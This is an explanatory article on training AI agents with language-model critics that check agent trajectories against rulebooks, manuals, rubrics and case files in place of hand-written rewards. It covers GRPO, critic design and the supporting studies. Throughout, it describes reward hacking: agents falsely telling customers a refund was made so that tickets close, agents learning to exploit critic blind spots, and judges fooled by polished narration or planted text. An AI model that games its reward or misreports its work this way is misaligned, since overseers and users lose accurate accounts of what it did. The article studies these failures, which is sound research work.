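# Language-model critics that review agent trajectories against knowledge sources in place of hand-written reward functions

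## Background: how agents are trained by reward

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps by calling software tools, running code or talking to users. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Traditionally, a programmer writes the reward function by hand. Alternatively, a second language model, called a critic, can read the record of the attempt, compare it with written knowledge such as a manual or a rulebook, and supply the training signal instead.

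### A refund agent and its trajectory

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The shop's rulebook allows returns within 30 days of delivery and requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before issuing any refund. The agent has tools to look up orders, issue refunds, and close support tickets. On 10 June, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived on 30 April, 41 days earlier. The agent should politely refuse and explain why.

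A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its actions and whatever the environment returned. In the kettle example, it contains the rulebook, the customer's messages, the agent's working notes, the order look-up and the delivery date it returned, the agent's replies, and the closing of the ticket. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

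The kettle case is invented, but it has a close real counterpart. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, calls tools that read and write a database, and has to follow a written rulebook. (They call the rulebook a "policy", a word that reinforcement learning uses for the model in training.)

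### Writing the reward by hand

A reward function maps what an agent did to a number, which training then tries to raise. In the textbook form that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, so in principle every single step can earn something. A programmer at the shop might start with less:

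```python
def reward(ticket):
    if ticket.status == "closed":
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

Rewarding the agent when the ticket's status is "closed" is a reasonable first attempt, because the shop wants its tickets closed and the status field is easy to read. But the function returns 1.0 both when the agent refuses the kettle refund and explains why, and when it writes that the money is on its way and closes the ticket without issuing anything.

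Agents often make such empty promises. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 trajectories from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of failed airline attempts and 47% of failed retail attempts, the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also operate tools and so can check. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, a crude method, but human labels agreed with the results on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Rewarding agents for closed tickets would strengthen this habit, which models already have.

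The obvious repair is to ignore the ticket and look at the shop's order and payment records:

```python
def reward(final_db, correct_db):
    return 1.0 if final_db == correct_db else 0.0
```

A programmatic check is a test in ordinary code that decides whether a task succeeded. Unit tests for software are a common kind. Yao and colleagues use programmatic checks to score τ-bench. An agent scores 1 on a task if the final database matches the one correct version and the agent's messages contain any text the task requires, such as a sum of money the customer asked about. Otherwise it scores 0.

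For the kettle, though, the correct final records contain no refund, so an agent that promises a refund and never issues it scores 1.0. So does an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identified this flaw in τ-bench itself, where an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Yao and colleagues had measured about 35% on the airline tasks for an agent running on GPT-4o, then a leading model. They also point out that an agent can issue the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the rulebook but produces the same final database, so the violation appears only in the trajectory.

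Both functions also return nothing until the conversation is over. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the subject with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target, so it gets feedback after every action. The refund agent, by contrast, might look up the order, misread the date, exchange eight messages with the customer and then issue the refund, only to receive a single zero at the end, with nothing to show which step caused it.

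Programmers often respond by adding partial rewards. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones for tool-using agents: points for correct formatting, for naming the right tool or parameter, and for the fraction of tool calls that run without error. These rewards help early in training, but they also push the agent toward whatever the programmer chose to reward. If each successful look-up earns a point, the agent earns more by looking up the same order five times than by looking it up once. Cao and colleagues say that extra rewards for intermediate steps can bias an agent toward inferior behaviour, and that good reward functions for complex tasks usually take much manual trial and error.

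### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Whatever the source of the number, training uses it in the same way.

1. The model attempts a task. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities that it computes, so two attempts at the same task usually differ.
2. The reward function scores the attempt.
3. For every token the model wrote, the algorithm computes which change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would make that token more likely in that context. It then multiplies the change by a measure of how good the attempt was. A negative measure makes the token less likely.
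4. The updated model attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter from the web edition of his book, gives a formula for the third step, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; M \cdot \nabla_{\theta} \log p_{\theta}(\text{token} \mid \text{context})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p_{\theta}$ for the probability that a policy with those weights gives the token, and the context is everything that came before it. The gradient term gives the direction that makes the token likelier, and $M$ is the measure of how good the result was.

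The raw reward is a poor choice for $M$, because a score of 1 means little on a task where every attempt scores 1. Most algorithms therefore use an advantage, which is how much better or worse an attempt did than a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method in early work on chatbots, gets its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts future reward from a given state. Reinforcement learning researchers also call this network a critic, but it only predicts a number and is unrelated to a reviewing critic, which reads a record and judges it.

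### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value function. A value function is typically about as large as the policy itself, so it costs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO instead compares attempts with one another. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, scores each to get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

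$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, and the algorithm applies the same value to every token of that attempt. If one attempt at the kettle task scores above the group's average, everything the agent wrote in it becomes more likely, from the look-up to the wording of the refusal.

The quantity that training maximises adds two safeguards:

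$$J = \underset{\text{attempts } i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\; \underset{\text{tokens } t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\; \min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The formula averages over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 in a single round. The last term penalises the updated model for drifting from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

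When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. This would soon happen with the closed-ticket reward. Once the agent closes every ticket, all attempts earn the same reward, so training cannot favor an honest refusal over a false promise. All tokens in an attempt also share one advantage, so if the agent looks up the order, reads the date correctly and then promises a refund anyway, a low score penalizes the look-up as much as the promise. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that a single reward at the end may not be enough for complex problems, and it also tries a version that scores each reasoning step.

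Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that the division enlarges the updates from groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping it in 2025 for that reason. Lambert notes that dropping it puts less weight on hard tasks where only one or two attempts succeed, which may be the tasks most worth learning from.

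Zhao and colleagues applied GRPO to customer service almost exactly as in the refund example. They trained on the 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer, eight attempts per task, at most 30 turns per attempt, and a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Their update skips the tokens that came from the customer or the tools, since the agent did not write them. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, matched or beat bigger open models such as DeepSeek-V3 on several tool-use benchmarks. So a single reward at the end can be enough to train a multi-step agent, at least when the model has first imitated some two thousand example trajectories, as theirs had. However, they removed τ-bench's test for required text because it interfered with learning to use the tools. After that, a wrong statement to the customer lowered the agent's reward only if it also left the database wrong.

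### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats the standard example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can simply close its cameras. The refund agent that closes tickets by making false promises is also reward hacking.

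In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. They distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer wants, from a proxy, which is what training measures. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all possible randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A designer therefore cannot make a proxy safe just by leaving out the details that are hard to measure. The theorem does not imply that a given training run will go wrong, since training visits only a small part of the space of policies.

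### Three sources of reward

Developers can learn a reward from human preferences by asking people which of two outputs is better and training a reward model to predict their choices. They can also use a programmatic check, which is ordinary code that tests whether the task succeeded. Or they can have a language model judge the output or the whole trajectory, usually with written criteria, and use its verdict as the reward.

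Concern about reward hacking has influenced which kind of reward is used. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning model on mathematics and code using programs that compared final answers and ran test cases. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs. General requests could not be checked this way, so the company used reward models meant to capture human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on that signal risked reward hacking.

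Anthropic recommends combining grading methods when evaluating agents, as opposed to training them. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid solutions that its author did not foresee. A language model can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts vary from run to run, cost more and need calibration against human graders. In Anthropic's sample configuration for a refund request, code confirms that the ticket is resolved and that a refund of no more than $100 went through. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the rulebook text it had retrieved. The kettle case depends on the last of these, which cannot be checked by comparing two databases.

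## What a reviewing critic is, and the argument for using one

To find out whether the refund agent based its refusal on the shop's rulebook, someone has to read the conversation alongside the rulebook. A reviewing critic is a language model that does this reading. In its full form, it takes the task, the trajectory and a knowledge source, which is stored text or data such as a manual, rulebook, document collection or reference answer. It returns a pass-or-fail verdict or a score, usually with reasons and sometimes with the trajectory steps that support the verdict.

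Suppose the agent looks up the kettle order, tells the customer the money is on its way and closes the ticket. A critic with the rulebook could return a fail and give two reasons: the kettle arrived 41 days before the request, past the 30-day limit, and the agent promised a refund it never issued. It could cite the look-up that returned the delivery date and the message that contained the promise. Both of the shop's hand-written reward functions would give this attempt full marks.

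Many papers call such a model a judge. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write its simplest form as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the object under judgement, $C$ is the context supplied with it and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The formula covers far more than reviewing critics, since $x$ may be a single answer and $C$ may hold very little. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, one prompt supplies the instruction, the trajectory and a few general guidelines, such as to look for errors and inconsistencies. It asks for an analysis followed by TRUE or FALSE. A judge working from that prompt reads a whole trajectory but has no manual or rulebook to check it against, so its results bear on only half of the idea.

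### Neighbouring kinds of model

Four other kinds of model also evaluate what an agent does, and the literature often gives them overlapping names.

| Model | What it reads | Source of its standard | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing critic | Task, trajectory, knowledge source | Text supplied with the case | Verdict or score, often with reasons |
| Value function | The attempt so far | Rewards seen in training | Predicted future reward |
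| Preference-trained reward model | Usually a complete response | Choices between pairs of outputs | Score |
| Process reward model | Each step | Labels on steps, or estimates of later success | Score for each step |
| Adviser | An unfinished attempt | Whether agents succeeded after its advice | Advice to the agent |

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, give the usual definition of a value function, in which the value of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is the expected sum of the rewards from then on:

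$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r(s_{t'},a_{t'})\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. After the refund agent misreads the delivery date, an accurate value function would return a low number because such conversations tend to end badly, but that number could not show which rule the agent was about to break.

A preference-trained reward model learns from choices made by people or, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, by another model. Either way, the standard ends up in the reward model's weights. If the shop extends its return window to 45 days, a developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model, whereas a critic, at least in principle, needs only the new rulebook.

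*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which score each step of an attempt, from outcome reward models, which score only the final answer. Step scores suit mathematics, where an annotator can mark a line of working right or wrong. An agent's steps are harder to mark because an action that looks unproductive may be a necessary part of exploring the environment (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026, *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*). *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore trains its model to predict the chance of eventual success after each step, which makes it very close to a value function. A reviewing critic can also score steps, but it does so by checking them against a text in its input.

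An adviser comments while the agent is still working, and its comments are not used to train the agent. In Caddie, a system built by Polezhaev and colleagues, an agent with fixed weights works on a task up to a randomly chosen step. The adviser, which they call a critic, then writes 16 alternative comments on the attempt so far. The agent continues once from each comment, and the final outcomes become the rewards for training the adviser. On questions that require combining several passages, the trained adviser raised a small agent's success rate from about 22% to 47%. However, the method needs a reward for the finished task, which is what a reviewing critic should supply.

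### Three hard cases

A judge that sees only the final answer is not a reviewing critic, even if it has the full rulebook. It could catch a message that promises a refund after 41 days. But if the agent had issued a legitimate refund without first asking the customer to confirm, the final message would look faultless. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the intended reward also covers the reasoning. The intended reward does cover the steps when an agent has procedural rules to follow. Studies of single-answer judges are still useful because they show how well a model applies written criteria.

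A judge given the correct answer counts as a reviewing critic if it reads the trajectory, because a reference answer is a knowledge source, though a narrow one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that supplying the answer turns judging into comparison. Someone must also have solved every task beforehand, whereas one rulebook covers every refund request the shop receives. Good results from a judge with the answer are therefore weak evidence that a judge with only a manual would do well.

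A judge that opens files or searches documents before deciding qualifies as well, but it works differently enough to need its own name.

### Passive judges and judges that gather evidence

You et al. call a judge passive when it decides from the supplied $x$ and $C$ alone. Such a judge may lack a decisive fact about the outside world. For instance, the refund tool might return "accepted", but the payment system might reject the transfer a minute later, after the log ends. The judge may also need knowledge that neither the log nor the model's training provides, such as current prescribing information for a drug. In the first version of their survey, from January 2026, they complained that passive judges assess a response by how correct it looks.

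An evidence-gathering judge, or agentic judge, works in a loop. It picks a check based on either a fixed plan or what it has found so far, runs the check, and records the result. After the last check, it reaches a verdict based on all its findings. In the kettle case, the judge might open the payment record and then search the rulebook for exceptions to the 30-day limit.

A critic gathers evidence if a check produces a finding that its verdict uses, and is otherwise passive. Running a fixed search before judging counts, and so does having one judge reconsider after reading another's objections. Averaging the scores of five judges does not count, even if their prompts give them different personas, and neither does planning checks that the judge never carries out. A critic that retrieves passages from a manual therefore gathers evidence, while one whose prompt already contains the whole manual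 is passive.

Every check for evidence takes time, which You and colleagues say limits the use of such judges inside a training loop. A judge with access to files and web pages may also accidentally change the environment or read text that someone planted to sway it, and a poor search result can make a wrong verdict look well supported. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative called SmartSnap, which trains the agent to capture visual evidence of its own success, so that a lightweight judge need only check a few snapshots. This reduces the work of judging but lets the agent choose the evidence.

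### What "in place of scalar rewards" can mean

A scalar reward is a single number. The phrase "in place of scalar rewards" covers two claims: that a critic can replace hand-written code as the source of the number, and that written feedback can replace the number itself.

Most training with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, relies only on the claim about the source. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

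$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Suppose the shop gives equal weight to the 30-day limit, the customer's confirmation and an honest closing message. An attempt that meets two of the three earns 0.67. A model has judged the parts, but GRPO still receives one number.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, argue for giving the agent more than a pass-or-fail reward. They point out that such a reward carries a single bit of information per attempt. One bit is the maximum, and on a task that the agent passes nine times in ten, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average. A sentence explaining that the agent misread the delivery date carries more information than a verdict and takes less work to produce than a full demonstration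 of the task.

However, numbers are hard to remove altogether. Hong and colleagues argue that a single score hides why an action was bad and how to improve it, so they train a critic to describe in words what will happen after each action. But the critic's descriptions include the reward the environment will give, so the method still needs that reward. They also assume that critiques of different actions can be ranked from worst to best, because each could be scored by how positive it sounds.

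The argument below is about where the reward number comes from. Replacing that number with an explanation also requires assuming that training can turn the explanation into the right change in behaviour.

### Premise 1: for many agent tasks, a useful reward is too hard to write by hand

Cao and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to language, since a reward for language tasks has to capture fine differences in wording. Under the shop's confirmation rule, for example, "Yes", "go on then" and "fine, do it" all confirm a refund, but "fine, what are my options?" does not. The variety of tasks adds to the difficulty. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a language model as judge because checking the system's state for each of its diverse tasks would be infeasible. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who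 Drives It* that even where programmers can write tests, the tests reveal only the failures they cover, and other methods are needed to identify the causes of failure and assess the quality of open-ended work.

But a check that is hard for a programmer to write may be easy for a language model. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes that people describe the behaviour they want and have a language model translate the description into reward code. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can write a program that passes correct solutions to a task and fails incorrect ones, given the task's instruction and environment but not the test cases. If models do this well, developers get checks that take little compute to run and give the same result every time, and they have much less reason to use critics.

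A fair comparison would use a model to write a check for each of many varied tasks, run the checks and a critic on the same unseen trajectories, and compare both sets of verdicts with careful human ones. The premise would hold for the tasks where the generated checks fail and more work does not fix them.

### Premise 2: the standard of good work is written down, or could be

Shops have rulebooks and software has manuals. In 2024, Cao and colleagues listed manuals and wikis among the texts that could help an agent learn. Where no suitable text exists, experts or models can write a rubric for the task. Constitutions are sets of principles meant for every task, and Shan and Shao treat rubrics and constitutions as the same kind of object at different levels of detail.

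However, much of what makes work good may never be written down. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that even human annotators disagree substantially about creative work, and writers cannot record a standard they do not share. Written rules also have gaps. For example, the shop's rulebook does not specify whether the 30 days start when the courier hands the kettle to a neighbour. A critic can apply an incomplete text faithfully and still reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi therefore distinguish misspecified criteria from wrong verdicts, and a more capable critic fixes only wrong verdicts.

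This premise is also in some tension with the claim that rewards are hard to code, because the more exactly someone writes down a standard, the easier it is to code. Critics are most useful where a rule is clear to a reader but hard to compute, as with the customer's confirmation.

Two measurements would help settle the matter. Several experts could judge the same trajectories using the text, to show whether it leads them to the same verdicts. Other experts could judge those trajectories without it, to show whether the attempts they approve are the ones that satisfy every written criterion.

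### Premise 3: a model with the text can tell good trajectories from bad ones

The hope is that checking is easier than doing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several versions of this idea. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it, and for many computational problems a solution is much quicker to check than to find. Judging whether an agent obeyed a rulebook looks similar, since the critic only has to find the relevant passage and compare the agent's actions with it.

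Chen and colleagues argue that a judge with neither the answer nor any outside standard has no such advantage. It must in effect solve the task itself and see whether the agent's answer matches. Suppose a task has $k$ possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability $c$, and its wrong answers spread evenly over the rest. It then approves a correct answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, is

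$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

With four options, a judge that can solve 70% of the tasks reaches 0.8, and one that can solve 25% does no better than chance. The judge does worse when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If it is as likely to endorse the agent's wrong answers as its right ones, it does no better than chance even if it can solve most of the tasks.

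Chen and colleagues restrict this result to judging without a rubric or external evidence, because either can supply a standard that does not depend on solving the task. That exception is the best reason to give a critic a knowledge source, though it is unclear how far it extends. A critic can look up the 30-day limit in the rulebook, but a programming manual seldom contains the fix for a particular bug, so a critic using one must still work out much of the answer.

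Trajectories are also difficult to judge because they include any false claims of success the agent made. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge may reward polished narration even when the action failed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that judges measure plausibility when they have no reference to check against.

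The direct test is to have one critic judge the same trajectories with the right text, with an irrelevant text and with none, and to compare its verdicts with known outcomes. The analysis should pair good and bad attempts at the same task, as Chen and colleagues do, because otherwise a judge that only detects which tasks are hard can appear to tell good attempts from bad. It should also count false fails and false passes separately. A false fail leads to a retry or a discarded sample, according to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, whereas a false pass certifies a broken agent and favours bad behaviour in training.

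### Premise 4: it still can after an agent has trained against its verdicts

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) set three conditions for a verifier. Its verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far fewer resources than producing an answer, and a model trained against it must be unable to earn reward systematically for false claims. They argue that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail the last condition when a model is optimised hard enough against them. A critic can be accurate on ordinary trajectories and still fail this condition, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that the critic wrongly approves.

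How much harm an error does depends on whether the agent can learn to cause it. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a good attempt and 0 for a bad one, let $\rho^+$ be the share of bad attempts that the critic passes, and let $\rho^-$ be the share of good attempts that it fails. If the errors are otherwise random, Gupta and Joshi show that the average verdict $\tilde{r}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

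GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the signal multiplied by the factor in brackets. It also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal again. With 20% false passes and 10% false fails, the factor in brackets is 0.7, so the agent should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly.

The calculation no longer holds when the critic's errors depend on something the agent controls. Suppose the critic passes any conversation that ends with a quotation from the rulebook. Attempts that happen to end with one receive more reward, so the agent quotes more often, and eventually it passes regardless of how it handled the refund. Developers can respond by updating the critic as the agent changes. WebRL, covered in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, trains its reward model on the agent's own recent trajectories for this reason.

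Accuracy on a fixed set of trajectories cannot settle the question, because training changes the trajectories. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates they collected came from fixed sets. A better experiment would train agents against the critic for a long time, from several random starting points, and regularly score fresh trajectories with a programmatic check or a reference judge (a stronger or independent evaluator that plays no part in training). If the critic's scores keep rising while the independent scores stall or fall, the premise is false for that critic.

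## The knowledge a critic checks against

The shop's rulebook is a convenient knowledge source because it is short enough to fit in the critic's prompt and the agent can read it too. Other sources are harder to use. A game manual is written for human players, a collection of 100,000 reports is too large to fit in a prompt, and a reference answer is useless for training if the agent can copy it. These differences affect how the critic is given the text and what the agent learns from the verdicts.

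### Game manuals

Researchers drew rewards from written instructions before language-model agents were common. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used the manuals that Atari's developers wrote for their video games. The agents were ordinary game-playing networks rather than language models, and such networks learn these games slowly. In Skiing, where a player must pass through gates and avoid trees, the best earlier method took 80 billion frames to learn the game, or about 100 years of continuous play. The manual could have shortened that training. According to the manual, hitting an obstacle loses the player time and the fastest run wins, so a reader can work out that trees are bad.

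Their system, Read and Reward, turns a manual into rewards in four steps.

1. A small language model, RoBERTa, searches the manual for answers to set questions. Some are general, such as what the objective is. Others ask what happens when the player hits a particular object, for ten objects that a word-frequency measure picks out of the text.
2. A larger question-answering model, Macaw, reads those answers and says yes or no to one question per object: should you hit it if you want to win?
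3. During play, ordinary code tracks the objects and registers a hit when one overlaps the player.
4. The code adds 5 to the agent's reward for hitting a "yes" object and subtracts 5 for a "no" object, on top of the game's own score.

The agent does not read the manual. Wu and colleagues tested the system on Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In the last three games, they withheld the score until the end to imitate tasks where success is known only late. The table gives final scores for two standard learning algorithms, A2C and the stronger Agent57.

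| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

The results are less clear when averaged over three training runs. A2C scored 455 on Ms. Pac-Man with the manual and 387 without, with a spread of more than 60 on each. Its reported average on Breakout with the manual is −4.5, which is probably a misprint, since Breakout has no negative scores. When the games gave points as usual, the manual did not raise final scores, though Wu and colleagues report that learning was still faster. On Skiing, where the system had to find the objects on the screen itself, it played 60% better than random after far fewer frames than Agent57 needs, but well below Agent57's level.

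In Read and Reward, replacing the official manuals with a few lines from Wikipedia left the scores unchanged, because Macaw's yes-or-no answers were much the same. This means very little of the text reached the agent. The Ms. Pac-Man manual mentions gobbling up the ghosts, which a player can do briefly after eating an energy pill, but one fixed answer about ghosts cannot include that exception. Read and Reward uses a text to fill in the blanks of a hand-written reward function. It is not a reviewing critic, since no model reads a trajectory.

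### Rulebooks and model specifications

AI companies write specifications that say which requests their models should answer, answer in part or refuse. Earlier training methods used such specifications only to produce labels and did not give them to the model being trained. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that gives the safety specification to both the reward model and the model in training.

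OpenAI first put the relevant part of the specification into a model's prompt and had the model reason about it before replying. A reward model with access to the specification acted as the critic and filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the specification from the prompts and trained the model on the filtered examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored new replies with access to the specification, which the model being trained had to remember.

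OpenAI trained o1 this way, and the model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of giving the reward model access to the text. Also, the tests covered replies to users, not trajectories of agents using tools.

*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the method makes a model the judge of its own outputs. It also warns that a model may learn only to avoid technical breaches of rules written in English. The first objection is serious if the judge and the trained model misread a rule in the same way, because the written rule then provides no independent check. Some later work, including *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*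 (2026), looks for improvements when the model answers instead of in the reward.

### Document collections

A large document collection is far too long to fit in a prompt, and almost all of it is irrelevant to any one task. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory dealt with this in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by converting documents into exam questions and marking schemes before training. They used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

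A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, first noted each document's genre, main contribution, central concepts and style of reasoning. It then wrote questions, each with a passage from the document and a rubric. It was instructed to write questions that test understanding more than recall and that make sense without the source. A last pass added expected terms and hints for checking. Each rubric has 5 to 10 criteria, each with a weight, a description, the elements a good answer must contain, expected keywords and a method of verification. Code removed incomplete examples. No person annotated the criteria, so a language model decided what counts as a good answer, although scientists and engineers wrote the source texts.

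During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, receives only the question and writes 32 answers to it. A cheaper judge, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the question, the passage, the rubric and one answer. It gives criterion $j$ a score $s_j$ between 0 and the criterion's weight $w_j$, and the reward is the share of the available marks:

$$r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j, \qquad W = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j$$

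Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer earns 5, 1.5 and 0. Its reward is 6.5 out of 10, or 0.65. The update is a variant of GRPO in which each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the other 31 answers to the same question. Partial marks matter most early in training, when a pass-or-fail reward would often be zero for all 32 answers, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Bhattarai and colleagues add that scoring each criterion separately lets some of the judge's independent errors cancel out. Each training step covers 64 questions and so takes 2,048 calls to the judge, which is why they use the expensive model only once, to write the rubrics.

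The model's average reward on questions it had not trained on rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary supervised training on questions and answers from the same documents. These figures are shares of marks, not of questions answered correctly. The same judge awarded the training rewards and the test marks, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare it with human graders or other judges. They accept that the model may have learned to score well with this particular judge.

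Four outside benchmarks, which compare answers with a fixed key, avoid that problem.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a stricter selection from GPQA) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Some of the apparently large gains on GPQA could come from learning to answer in the required form, since the untrained model did no better than guessing among the four options. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of eight points means 16 more correct answers. Bhattarai and colleagues trained the model once and report no margins of error.

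The experiment also lacks a control that isolates the effect of the knowledge source, such as a judge given the rubric but no passage, or one given a passage from an unrelated document. The gains may come more from the rubrics, or from practice on technical questions, than from the documents. The study also grades only single answers, with no tools or environment. The paper describes multi-turn tasks as a straightforward extension but does not test one.

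### Reference answers and case files

A reference answer goes into the critic's prompt and has to stay out of the agent's. It is often a single line, such as a number or a diagnosis, but it can be much fuller. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to hold medical consultations with simulated patients, and the critic checked each consultation against the patient's complete file.

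Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 57,000 cases based on a published data set of symptoms and diseases. Each case includes the patient's symptoms, medical history, medication and correct diagnosis, and some include a fact that the patient reveals only if asked directly. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes a blood pressure pill. The agent has to ask for its name to make the diagnosis, because the drug, lisinopril, can cause such swelling.

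A consultation can run to 60 messages and eight tool calls, with which the agent submits its diagnosis, treatment plan and notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades the transcript and these documents. It does so in eight separate calls, each covering one group of criteria and only the material relevant to that group, but always with the patient file. It gives 26 scores on five-point scales. Code rescales them to run from 0 to 1, averages them within six areas and computes

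$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(2r_{\text{diagnosis}} + 3r_{\text{management}} + r_{\text{intake}} + r_{\text{communication}} + r_{\text{documentation}} + r_{\text{style}}\right) - P$$

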